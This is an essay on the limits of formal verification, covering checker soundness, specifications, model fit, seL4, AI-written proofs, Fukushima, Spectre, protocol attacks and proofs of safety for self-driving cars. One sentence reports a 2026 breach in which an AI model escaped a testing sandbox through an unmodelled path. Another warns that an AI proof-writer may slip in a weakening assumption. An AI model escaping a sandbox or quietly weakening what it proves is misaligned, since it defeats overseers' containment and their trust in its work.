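A perfect checker confirms only that a proof follows the rules of its theory, and an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including false ones. Kang and Kim show that for a safety claim, the theory's consistency is enough to guarantee that what it proves is true. Suppose the theory proved that an unsafe program is safe. Some input would cause a violation within a finite number of steps, and running the program on that input for that many steps would show it. Any theory with basic arithmetic can reproduce that finite calculation, so the theory would also prove that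 the program is unsafe and would therefore be inconsistent.

Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove it, but then we have to assume that the stronger theory is consistent. *Lean4Lean* (2024) cites a proof by Carneiro that Lean's theory is consistent relative to a strengthened version of ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. Of the four conditions, consistency gives an engineer the least reason to worry, because it is a single assumption shared by every proof in the theory, and logicians have been examining theories of this kind for a century.

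The specification deserves more attention because it is often new. The robot's specification defines harm as contact between the robot and an obstacle, and the proof guarantees a gap of 0.6 metres between them. If someone loads a plank that sticks out 0.7 metres in front, the plank can hit a shelf while the robot itself touches nothing. The proof is valid and the claim is true, but the warehouse manager also wanted the load not to hit anything.

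Böhme describes a similar omission in a real product. Google's Markup tool let Android users crop their pictures, but it only marked the unwanted part as cropped and left the data in the file, because nobody had thought to require that cropping delete it. Someone who cropped a card number out of a photo could therefore still have sent the number. A proof that the tool never *displays* the cropped part could have been sound without protecting anyone's card number.

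Kang and Kim consider only the last condition, that the model fits the deployed system, peculiar to engineering. Mathematicians also need a sound checker, a consistent theory and the right definitions, but a theorem about prime numbers does not have to match a machine. The robot's theorem is useful only if *d* corresponds to a real distance, *v* to a real speed, and nothing happens on the warehouse floor that cannot happen in *M*. Kang and Kim treat this correspondence as a definition inside the formal system, so no derivation can show that it is wrong. Someone has to check it by comparing the model with the machine, and in security an attacker will be making the same comparison.

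Kang and Kim also suggest that everything except the fit of the model can be shared between proofs. That seems right for the checker, the theory and standard mathematical definitions, but less convincing for specifications, because a new robot may need new ones. If it carries liquids, for example, somebody will have to define what counts as a spill.

### The dispute over program verification

Computer scientists argued about most of this decades ago. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) claimed, in a passage that Böhme reprints, that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem when its proof holds up as colleagues read it, lecture on it, simplify it and use it in their own work. Proofs about programs don't get this scrutiny, they argued, because they are long and dull and nobody wants to read them. They also pointed out that the specification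 of a real program can be nearly as complicated as the program, and that programs keep changing.

Verifiers answered that a machine can check a proof that no person would read. They also argued that a programmer who develops a program together with its proof, as Dijkstra recommended, ends up with a simpler proof than someone who tries to verify finished code. Today Kang and Kim similarly recommend building systems that contain AI agents so that each system has a safety proof before deployment.

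The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) made a more basic objection. He argued that a program on paper is an abstract object that people can prove things about, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, whose behavior they can learn only from experience. He concluded that nobody can verify what a real machine will do. Ten furious verification researchers wrote to the journal in protest. They thought Fetzer was attacking a claim they had never made. Others replied that every engineer uses mathematical models to reason about physical things. A bridge designer, for example, calculates loads even though the calculation can't show that the steel has no flaws.

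Fetzer was right about the logic, and his objection amounts to Kang and Kim's condition that the model must fit the system. But it only counts against people who forget that a proof of safety depends on this condition. If verifiers never promised more than a conditional guarantee, the remaining disagreement is about how useful that guarantee is, which depends on the system. It is very useful for a small program on well-understood hardware, but less useful for a robot among people, where much of the danger may lie outside the model.

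People have now verified software that matters, contrary to the prediction of De Millo and colleagues, but their account of trust has held up better. The Lean bugs set off the kind of process they admired: one person published a suspicious result, another reduced it to its essentials, and the developers fixed the fault in public. However, the community had to examine only the checker, which thousands of proofs share, rather than each proof. Böhme draws a related conclusion, but proposes a systematic search for counterexamples where De Millo and colleagues relied on a community of readers. In this search, researchers find an attack that succeeds despite the proof, repair both the system and the proof method that missed the attack, and start again.

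### What proofs of software now cover

The best-known verified program is probably seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what all other programs can do). Böhme gives its size as 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof, about 23 for each line of code. One of its proofs established that programs cannot read or alter information in violation of a stated policy, although the model left out the timing effects that the Spectre attack later exploited. Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years, which few companies could afford for a product they update every month.

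AI has reduced the work needed to write such proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on generated inputs. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and it sometimes had to patch a library before it could prove anything about it. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines, 900 times as many as Böhme gives for seL4. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts them at a billion. Either way, De Millo and colleagues were right that nobody would read such proofs, so confidence in them rests almost entirely on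 the checker.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs of narrow claims. The proofs cover 239 entry points, which are small test programs that feed an input to a library. They show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs hold within a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor.

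Within those limits, the result covers far more inputs than any amount of testing could, because the number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. It guarantees nothing outside them. A function that no entry point calls may still crash. The theorem doesn't require correct output, so an image library that decodes every photo as a grey square satisfies it, as long as it exits normally. Most laptops don't have a RISC-V processor, so they run different compiled code from the code in the proof.

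Work on more common processors has begun. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program compiled for x86, the family of processors in most PCs and servers. x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V. Leip's team, like Anthropic's, works on the compiled program instead of the source code. This removes from *A* the sizeable assumption that the compiler translated the source correctly, but the proof still relies on the model of the processor.

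### Where the doubt goes when proofs get cheaper

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a braking program is unsafe in use. Possible mistakes in the code account for 6 percentage points, mistakes in the specification for 2 and mistakes in the model for 2. A machine-checked proof removes nearly all of the 6 points and none of the other 4. The engineer's estimate falls to just over 4 per cent, and almost all of the remaining risk comes from the specification and the model.

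Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Their example is a report by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny asked the model Opus 5.5 to formalise a software toolkit in Lean, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and timing faults. Tolmach and Klaus think this is a very good way to find bugs. But it doesn't yet settle whether the toolkit is correct, because a checked proof applies only to its own model and specification, and in a run like Cherny's the AI writes those too.

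When proofs take little work to produce, specifications may get worse, or at least less familiar to the people who rely on them. The seL4 team spent years with their specification. When a proof fails, the fault is often in the specification, and a person who has struggled with the proof will notice. Someone who receives a finished proof from an AI system misses that chance to find faults. The system may have got past a difficult step by adding an assumption, such as that a robot never sets off again after stopping, and the proof checker will accept the weaker theorem as readily as the original.

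But the need for proofs is growing. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, observes that people understand programs less well when AI agents write them, so they need some other way to be sure that the code is right. Kleppmann would rather have a proof of AI-written code than have people review it, and would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code. This seems reasonable where the specification is short and clear. "The program never reads outside its own memory" is short and applies to almost any program, which helps explain why the 123 libraries made a good first target. "The robot never injures anyone" is just as short, but it takes a good deal of work to decide what it means for a machine with wheels, a sensor and a load.

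People can test a specification itself by looking for bad behaviour that it permits, as in the examples of the robot that never leaves its charger and the overhanging plank. AI systems can help with this search, though they can help less with testing the brakes. An AI system can now produce the robot's proof in a few seconds, but someone still has to drive the robot across the warehouse floor, wet and dry, and measure how quickly it stops.

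## How the assumptions of a model limit the claim

If any of its assumptions is false, the proof about the warehouse robot guarantees nothing. A quantity can leave the range the engineer allowed for, or the model can lack a variable that turns out to matter. The people in the model may behave better than real people. Even if the model is accurate, the specification may omit a harm, or the computer's arithmetic may differ slightly from the proof's. Distinguishing these failures helps because a remedy for one often does nothing for another. Better tyres help on a wet floor, for example, but not if the robot's load spills when it brakes.

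### A quantity leaves its range

On a wet floor, the robot brakes at only half the assumed rate and needs 2.4 metres to stop, but its sensor range allows only 2 metres. The model has a variable for the braking rate, and the engineer's only mistake was to assume that the rate never drops that low. This kind of failure is the easiest to look for because the quantity is already in the model, and the engineer only has to ask how much it can vary. That question can be very hard to answer if the variation depends on rare events.

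At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, the quantity was the height of a tsunami. According to the 2015 accident report by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, the seawalls had a design height of 5.5 metres. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck offshore, and the first wave to arrive ran up to 4 or 5 metres. The walls held it back. The largest wave came about ten minutes later and ran up to 14 or 15 metres. (Run-up is the height that the water reaches at its furthest point inland, which isn't quite the same as its height at the wall, but this wave overwhelmed the walls.)

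The flood then made several other assumptions false at once. The earthquake had already cut the power lines to the site, which the designers had foreseen, and the emergency diesel generators had started. After the flood, only one of the 13 generators was still supplying power. The batteries should have lasted eight hours without any generator, but in three of the six units the water disabled the batteries or their connections within about 15 minutes. The operators had no procedure for losing generators and batteries together, and the fuel in three reactors melted. The generators and batteries were meant to be separate layers of protection, but both relied on the site staying dry.

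The original hazard estimates rested mainly on historical records from Japan. Japanese scientists didn't consider a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible, although comparable ones had struck similar zones in Chile, Alaska and Sumatra. The plant's operator, TEPCO, had reason to doubt these estimates. It had run a trial calculation using a newer model, published in 2002, of where tsunamis start, and the result was close to the flood levels of 2011. TEPCO was still evaluating the matter when the tsunami struck and had taken no extra precautions.

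### The model omits a variable

Every obstacle in the robot's model is stationary, so the model cannot represent a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second. From full speed, the robot takes 1.2 seconds and 1.4 metres to stop. The person covers 1.8 metres in that time, so the robot must detect them at least 3.2 metres away to avoid a collision. If the sensor detects the person at 2 metres, the two collide about 0.6 seconds later, while the robot is still moving at about 1.2 metres per second. The sensor, the reaction time and the brakes all perform as assumed, so an engineer who checked the written assumptions afterwards would find them all true.

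Missing variables also interact with the ones in the model. If the floor is wet and a person is walking towards the robot, the necessary gap is 5.7 metres. Adding the two corrections separately, 1 metre for the floor and 1.8 for the person, would give only 4.2 metres, because the person keeps walking during the 2.2 seconds the robot now takes to stop. Drawing on Fukushima, the IAEA similarly recommends assessing natural hazards in combination.

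The 2013 proof of confidentiality for the seL4 microkernel used a model that did not include timing as a variable, so the proof does not rule out leaks through timing. Four years later, researchers found the Spectre attack, which exploits such leaks. Modern processors save time by guessing which way a program will branch and starting work before they know. If the branch depends on a secret, that work slightly changes how long the program takes, and an attacker can infer the secret by measuring that time.

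Adding time to the model is not enough either. As Böhme explains, engineers could prevent Spectre by forbidding the processor from running ahead on branches that depend on secrets. They could prevent Meltdown, a related attack, by requiring that the number of successful cache look-ups not depend on secrets. But processors have many other shortcuts, and chip makers keep inventing new ones. To recover the full guarantee, the seL4 team would have to write a formal condition for every shortcut that might leak secrets.

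Axios's *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes how a sandbox for testing AI agents failed in July 2026 through a path that the model of the sandbox did not include.

### The model idealises people or opponents

An engineer who adds people to the model has to decide what they can do. If the model assumes that they walk at up to 1.5 metres per second, the proof doesn't cover a courier who runs or an employee who jumps in front of the robot to see it brake. Opponents are a greater problem because they deliberately look for actions that the model excludes.

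In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two computers confirm each other's identity. Each computer sends the other a fresh random number, encrypted so that only the intended recipient can read it, and checks that the number comes back. Needham, Michael Burrows and Martín Abadi later analysed the protocol in a formal logic and concluded that each side ends up with the right beliefs about the other, but in 1995 Gavin Lowe found an attack on the protocol.

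The logic assumed that the participants were honest, so the only opponent was an outsider. Lowe allowed the opponent to be a legitimate user as well. Suppose Alice starts an ordinary conversation with Mallory. Mallory decrypts her opening message, encrypts it again for Bob, and sends it to him as if it came from Alice. Bob's reply contains a random number that only Alice can read. Mallory passes the reply to Alice, who takes it for Mallory's own answer, decrypts the number and sends it back to Mallory. Mallory can then send the number to Bob, who believes he is talking to Alice.

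The attack works without breaking any encryption. Lowe repaired the protocol by having Bob include his own name in the reply. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 17 years, and ordinary testing would probably not have found it, because honest users never behave like Mallory.

### A missing harm, or different arithmetic

A specification can leave out a harm even when the model is accurate. Böhme cites Nakamoto's consensus protocol, which Bitcoin uses to get computers that don't trust each other to agree on a single record of payments. Researchers proved that the protocol guarantees safety and liveness in their technical senses. But those guarantees did not stop a malicious participant from voting more than once, or an attacker from splitting the network so that nobody could rely on a confirmed payment. Researchers have since defined further properties to deal with both problems.

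Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, considers wrong requirements the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, whether or not they have been proved correct. The programmers faithfully implement requirements that are wrong.

The arithmetic in a proof can also differ from the machine's, because proofs usually treat quantities as real numbers with unlimited precision, while computers store a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Rushby mentions the square root function as another case where limited precision can break an assumption of a proof. Rounding hardly matters for the robot, which has 0.6 metres to spare.

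Rounding matters more for neural networks, which may add up thousands of numbers to produce one score. Verifiers for such networks try to prove, for instance, that no slight change to a picture of a stop sign changes how the network classifies it. The proof may require showing that one score always exceeds another, perhaps by a tiny amount. In 2025 Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity showed that a verifier can correctly bound a network's output in exact, real-number arithmetic and still be wrong about its output in use, which depends on the precision of the chip and the order in which it does the additions. They built networks that detect these details and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. An ordinary network is unlikely to do this by accident, so the result is most worrying for someone who has to trust a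 network from an unknown supplier.

Compilers can cause a similar mismatch. Suppose a program overwrites a password in memory after using it. Because the program never reads that memory again, a compiler may remove the overwrite as unnecessary. Böhme cites work by D'Silva and colleagues on such optimisations, which provably preserve the program's results but leave the password in memory for an attacker to find.

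### How often proved systems fail through their assumptions

Böhme reports a more systematic search for such failures by Bognar and colleagues, who examined two designs for small processors that protect sensitive code from other software on the same device. Both designs had formal security proofs. The researchers identified nine assumptions and found a successful attack on every one. The assumptions ranged from subtle ones, such as that protected code can resume only once after an interruption, to mundane ones, such as that all components use the same key size. Because the researchers were looking for assumptions to attack, their result does not show what share of all assumptions in such proofs is false.

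In a broader study published in 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. Each system had a machine-checked proof. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Most of the bugs were where the proved code met unproved code, such as the parts that handle files and network messages. They also searched for months for mistakes in the protocols, which the proofs covered, and found none. This is good evidence against relying on proofs alone, but also good evidence for the proofs, since they seem to have eliminated the kind of mistake they covered.

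Rushby ranks the risks in formal verification in much the same way, from personal experience. The greatest is that someone has stated the requirements, design or assumptions incorrectly in the formal language. Gaps in what the proof covers come second, and faults in the proof tool are a distant third. When researchers ran the first automated checks on a collection of formal specifications, some of them industrially important, they found flaws in most. But a flaw in a specification invalidates a theorem only if the proof uses it. Other people have found mistakes in several of Rushby's own specifications, and none of those mistakes invalidated the theorems.

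### Can anyone prove that a car is safe?

The proofs for two small processor designs rested on nine false assumptions between them, and a car on a public road is harder to model. Manheim still argues in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* that a proof about such a car is feasible if the claim is narrow enough. The proposal is to start with a proved microkernel, add sensors with known failure rates, and put the driving itself under a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

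RSS comes from the company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin by giving up on a guarantee of no accidents. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other cars on every side, can do nothing to ensure that none of them drives into it, and a car that had to avoid such situations would never leave the garage. So they aim for a guarantee that the car never causes an accident for which it is to blame. For one car following another, the driver behind is responsible for keeping enough distance. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, give the distance as

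$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

or zero if this is negative. Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* while it responds, and then brakes at *b* or more. The front car brakes at *B* at most. If the front car is stationary and the rear one doesn't accelerate, this is just the stopping distance of the warehouse robot, and with the robot's figures it gives the same 1.4 metres.

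Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, replied to Manheim in the comments on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". An open world is one in which new kinds of things can turn up. Dietterich argued that to drive safely in such a world, a car has to detect when something is unfamiliar. It can do this only if its internal representation separates the familiar from the unfamiliar, and nobody can guarantee that. Even if the car sees everything, it must also predict the movements of toddlers, deer, kangaroos, and people on new kinds of electric vehicles.

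Manheim accepted this in general but denied that it affects the narrower claim that a car does not *cause* accidents. Another commenter objected that the post had originally claimed more, namely that if other cars follow the rules, a car following RSS will only "have" accidents if its sensors are wrong. The commenter pointed out that the road might be too slippery, or that the car might misread the layout of a junction. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump into the road, meteors and lightning. Manheim also added "modulo assumptions" to the title at Dietterich's suggestion.

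Dietterich is right about unconditional claims, and people who work on RSS say much the same about other road users. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) calls it impossible to ensure future safety without assumptions about how other vehicles behave, and *Vision Zero* (2019) limits its mathematical guarantees to traffic in which everyone complies with RSS. But I think Dietterich's reason does not rule out every proof in an open world.

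A proof requires that the sensor registers a dog and that the dog stays below some top speed, but not that the robot recognises it as a dog. If that speed is 10 metres per second, the robot needs a gap of 13.4 metres, and the same gap covers any other animal or device that is no faster. The robot has to drive very cautiously because it doesn't identify what is in front of it. Someone still has to find out whether the bound on speed is true and whether the sensor misses glass doors.

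Manheim's narrower claim is sound as a conditional, but replacing "have" with "cause" removes only the assumption that other people behave properly, not the assumptions about physical conditions. Suppose a car follows at the RSS distance for a dry road, then hits a patch of ice and slides into the car in front. Under the RSS principle the car behind is to blame, so it has caused an accident even though everyone else followed the rules. Koopman and colleagues list several such events, including brakes that overheat or are splashed by a puddle, and a lorry spilling slime eels across the road. Manheim would leave these to ordinary engineering analysis and failure rates, which is reasonable but makes the claim about the whole car partly probabilistic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar division, giving a 100 per cent guarantee for the car's planning and setting a target rate for sensing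 errors.

The distance formula also misses collisions that happen before the two cars stop, because it compares only where they come to rest. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, the front one brakes at 0.3 *g* at most (*g* is about 9.8 metres per second squared), and the rear one can brake at 1 *g*. The formula allows a gap of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of where the front one stops. But if the rear car takes half a second to respond and accelerates at 0.3 *g* during that time, it hits the front car before stopping. The corrected formula of Koopman and colleagues requires a gap of 1.4 metres.

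A claim about blame also gives little information about how many people get hurt. If a pedestrian runs out from behind a van and the car cannot stop, the claim is still true. Manheim defends this by arguing that nobody expects human drivers to prevent every such accident, and that a system responsible for all harm around it would need to control everyone. That seems right for judging a driver, but a city deciding whether to allow the cars would also want to know the injury rate, regardless of fault.

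### What engineers can do about assumptions

The simplest remedy is to write the assumptions down. Some proof tools can list every axiom and definition that a theorem depends on, and people can then check the list. Testers can also use the list to choose what to attack. Rushby notes that people who test secure systems by attacking them target the assumptions of the proofs, as real attackers would. But a list contains only what somebody has thought of. Manheim added the exceptions for pedestrians and meteors after readers objected, and no tool could have listed processor timing as an assumption of the seL4 proof, because the proof's model had no variable for it.

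Engineers can also restrict the conditions of use. The warehouse manager can fence off the robot's aisles and keep it parked until the floor is dry. The claim then covers fewer situations, but its assumptions are more likely to hold in them. For cars, Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions of use into many small regions, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and proving safety separately in each. A single following distance based on the worst case would be much too long for good conditions. At 25 metres per second, the safe distance ranges from 1.4 metres to 727 metres, depending on the range of braking rates assumed for the two cars. A follower needs 727 metres if it is on ice behind a car whose braking has no upper limit, but about 40 metres is enough if both cars have good brakes on a good road.

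The proofs then hold within each region, but the car may be wrong about which region it is in. Koopman and colleagues suggest using context to choose the region, for example by assuming ice on a bridge in near-freezing weather even if the car has detected none. This doesn't cover a car that is forced out of its region. A car may start down a hill on dry road and hit ice halfway, when it is too late to keep a longer distance. For such cases they propose defensive regions, in which the car stays as safe as it can outside its intended conditions.

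Monitoring during operation can catch some of these changes. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an arrangement with two controllers. An advanced controller, which may be too complex to prove anything about, normally drives the car. A simple one carries out a response that has been proved safe, such as braking, and a switch hands control to it when the car no longer meets the safety condition. The proof covers only responses that begin while the condition still holds, so the switch has to act early enough. The car must also be able to check the condition from present speeds and distances.

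A monitor on the robot could measure its braking rate at every stop and lower its top speed if the rate fell below 2. That would help after the first slow stop on a wet floor, but not during it. For this reason, Koopman and colleagues suggest that cars test their brakes from time to time. A monitor can also fail along with the system it monitors. At Fukushima, the operators of two reactors could no longer read the pressure or the water level because the instruments had lost power too. *Certified Control* argues that the classic kind of monitor is insufficient for self-driving cars because it cannot have all three of the properties the job needs. A commenter on Manheim's post worried that simple, proved code placed between a neural network and the steering might have to either forbid so much that the car drove badly or allow actions that nobody had proved safe. Manheim replied that for most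 of the RSS rules the code would only have to limit speed.

Someone also has to act on what the monitoring reveals. TEPCO, for example, had not yet acted on its trial calculation. Dietterich, citing the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, thinks the biggest threat to a system's safety is often budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover in the organisation that maintains it.

Margins are useful because they work even if nobody notices that an assumption has failed. At Fukushima, the ground shaking also significantly exceeded the design assumptions, but the IAEA found no sign that it had affected the plant's main safety features. Japanese engineers had designed conservatively for earthquakes but had left no comparable margin for floods.

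The robot could also have a margin if it moved more slowly. With its sensor range of 2 metres, it can stop before contact from 1.8 metres per second on a wet floor, or from 1.3 on a dry floor with people walking towards it. To stop in time on a wet floor with people walking towards it, it must slow to 0.8 metres per second, less than half its original speed, and it would still hit someone who runs towards it at 5 metres per second.

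## What a failure refutes, and how a claim can be protected from refutation

Suppose that one morning the robot drives into a pallet. The engineer has proved that no collision occurs if the assumptions hold and the model fits the warehouse. Writing *A* and *M* for those two conditions and *H* for the collision, the logic is short:

$$(A \wedge M) \Rightarrow \neg H \quad\text{and}\quad H, \quad\text{so}\quad \neg A \ \text{or}\ \neg M$$

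At least one of the two conditions was false that morning, but the collision alone does not show which. The brakes may have been too weak, or the sensor may have detected the pallet late. Someone may have been pushing the pallet along the aisle, which the model cannot represent because all its obstacles are stationary. If the manufacturer had tested the claim but not proved it, the claim might also be false within the model, for example because of a fault in the braking program.

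### Duhem and Quine

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that no experiment in physics can refute a hypothesis in isolation. Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water, and François Arago, who had proposed the experiment, seems to have thought that this conclusively refuted the theory. Duhem pointed out that the prediction also depended on assumptions about how water attracts and repels the projectiles. Physicists could have changed those assumptions instead of giving up the theory, and Duhem was sure that they would have found a version that agreed with Foucault's result if they had tried.

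Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who cannot dissect the patient and has to infer the illness from symptoms of the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a stopped watch apart and examine the wheels one by one. The warehouse engineer is usually closer to the watchmaker, because she can remove the brakes and test them on a bench, and can check the log for when the sensor first detected the pallet. Each of these checks relies on another instrument, but a force gauge that has given sensible readings for fifty other robots is unlikely to be at fault.

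In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further, arguing that people can hold any statement true "come what may" if they change enough of their other beliefs. They may have to plead hallucination or give up a law of logic to do so. A manufacturer could likewise insist that its robot has never hit anything by claiming that the log is corrupt, the witnesses are mistaken and the dent was already there. *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* (Joy, 1979) argues that Duhem's position does not imply that one can always save a hypothesis by adjusting other assumptions.

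Larry Laudan replied to Quine that people may be psychologically able to keep any belief, but nobody has shown that doing so is always reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* considers this reply too quick, because on Quine's view the rules for what is reasonable are themselves beliefs that people might revise. That may be a fair defence of Quine, but it gives the manufacturer little help, because accident investigators already have standards for logs and witnesses, and the manufacturer relies on the same standards when it presents its own brake tests.

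### What survives the collision

If the investigators find that the floor was wet, the failure doesn't refute the conditional claim, as in the earlier example of the mopped floor. It does refute the claim that *this* robot is safe in *this* warehouse, because that claim included the claim that the assumptions hold there. So the manufacturer can truthfully say that its proof is valid even though the customer's robot wasn't safe. A contract that specified which claim the customer was paying for would have prevented an argument about this.

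The warehouse manager can switch the robot off without knowing which premise was false, but the engineer needs to find out before repairing it. Until the engineer finds out, the same doubt applies to every other robot the manufacturer has sold based on the same assumptions and model, including those that have never hit anything.

### Narrowing the claim afterwards

The manufacturer can also reply that its claim covered only foreseen states, and that a pallet wrapped in clear film was not one of them. If the robot later hits a black pallet, the manufacturer can exclude black pallets too. If this continues, "foreseen" ends up meaning "a state in which the robot doesn't crash", and the claim is then true of every robot. *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot) gives the classic example, "no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge".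 Someone defending that claim can count every Scotsman who leaves out sugar as support and exclude any who adds it as not a true Scotsman.

Mathematicians do this too. Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra (solids with flat faces) is that the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Campbell's *Grappling with Monsters* mentions a counterexample, the "crested cube", which is a small cube on top of a larger one. It has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 11 faces, and 16 − 24 + 11 = 3.

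Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, sorts the possible responses to a counterexample. *Monster-barring* means redefining "polyhedron" so that the crested cube isn't one. *Exception-barring* means keeping the definition but restricting the formula, either by excluding the known exceptions one at a time or by retreating to a class that seems safe, such as solids without dents or holes. *Lemma-incorporation* means finding the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and adding that step's condition to the theorem. For example, the best-known proof of Euler's formula assumes that a line from one corner of a face to another always cuts the face in two. The crested cube has a ring-shaped face, where the small cube sits, and a single cut from the ring's inner edge to its outer edge leaves it in one piece.

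Suppose the robot collides with an oncoming forklift. A monster-barrer denies that a forklift is an "obstacle". Someone who excludes exceptions one at a time adds "except forklifts", then has to add "except trolleys" a few weeks later. An engineer who goes back to the proof finds that it assumed the gap to an obstacle shrinks at the robot's own speed. The amended claim is that the robot hits nothing as long as no gap closes faster than the robot's own speed. This condition applies to forklifts, trolleys and people alike, and the claim still covers a forklift that is driving away.

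Popper's rule was that a scientist may rescue a theory with an auxiliary hypothesis only if the addition makes the whole system easier to refute. In the 1840s, Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown eighth planet was pulling Uranus off course. They calculated where the planet should be, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, and astronomers supposed that another planet, Vulcan, was near the sun. There was no such planet, and Einstein's theory of general relativity later explained the difference. Both additions obeyed Popper's rule, since an astronomer could search for either planet and fail to find it.

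"The floor was wet" also obeys the rule, because anyone can wet the floor and measure whether the robot's braking deceleration falls below the 1.25 metres per second squared it needs. "Conditions were exceptional" breaks the rule because it doesn't name a condition anyone could test.

Engineers sometimes have good reason to break the rule. A claim that excludes wet floors prohibits less than the old one, so by Popper's standard it is a step backwards, but a narrow claim that is true is more useful to a warehouse manager than a broad one that is false. The narrowing is dishonest if engineers pretend that the old claim was never refuted, or that nothing has to change in the warehouse. Somebody now has to keep the robot parked while the floor dries.

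### Fixing the claim in advance

The obvious remedy is for the manufacturer to write down the states, the harm and the assumptions before the robot starts work, along with the observations that would count against each. For the robot, the list might look like this:

| Fixed in advance | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The brakes manage at least 2 m/s² on every floor in the building | One measured stop below 2 |
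| The sensor detects every object in the aisles at 2 metres or more | One first detection at less than 2 metres |
| The brakes come on within 0.2 seconds of detection | A longer delay in the log |
| Nothing except the robot moves in the aisles while it is working | A forklift, trolley or person on the security camera |
| Under all these conditions, the robot touches no obstacle | Contact while every condition above held |

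If the manufacturer claims that the sensor detects "every object in the aisles", a collision with a glass door refutes the claim, even if nobody considered glass when writing it. No unforeseen object could refute the narrower claim that the sensor detects "the objects we tested". Contact while all the conditions held would mean that the model omits something or that the proof contains a mistake.

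In IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), Herley also recommends that managers of company networks describe the evidence that would convince them they're wrong. Physicists can easily do this for Newton's laws, but it is harder to get people to do it in fields without the habit. Herley and van Oorschot recount a three-year effort to make contributors to a security workshop state their hypotheses explicitly. The effort achieved almost nothing, because enforcing the rule would have left the workshop without papers.

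### Why security requirements accumulate

Some claims cannot be refuted, however carefully people word them. For example, a robot without bumpers could work for ten years without a collision and still not refute the earlier rule that warehouse robots need rubber bumpers. Herley derives this from the logic of sets. Let *Y* be the set of all systems that will avoid harm, and *X* the set of all systems that include a given measure, such as a bumper or a long password.

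1. An incident shows that a system is outside *Y*. No period without incidents shows that a system is inside *Y*, because the harm may still be to come.
2. "The measure is sufficient" means that everything in *X* is also in *Y*. To refute it, an observer needs one system that has the measure and suffers harm, and people do observe such systems.
3. "The measure is necessary" means that everything in *Y* is also in *X*. To refute it, an observer needs a system that lacks the measure and is in *Y*. By the first step, nobody can observe that a system is in *Y*.

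Herley used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the advice that such passwords are insecure.

Proof does not avoid this problem. A proof that a measure is necessary has to assume that attackers *can* do something, such as steal the file of scrambled passwords. If no attacker has done it, that does not refute the assumption, because one still might. A proof that a measure is sufficient assumes instead that attackers *cannot* do something, and a single attack that does it would refute that assumption.

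As a result, each new attack is a reason to add a requirement, and nothing that happens afterwards is a reason to remove one. People also start treating sufficient measures as necessary without noticing, because the same successes support both claims. This can make the list impossible to satisfy. For example, either parking the robot in its charging bay or fencing off its aisle is enough to keep forklifts from hitting it, but if a standard required both at all times, neither the robot nor the forklifts could fetch the goods.

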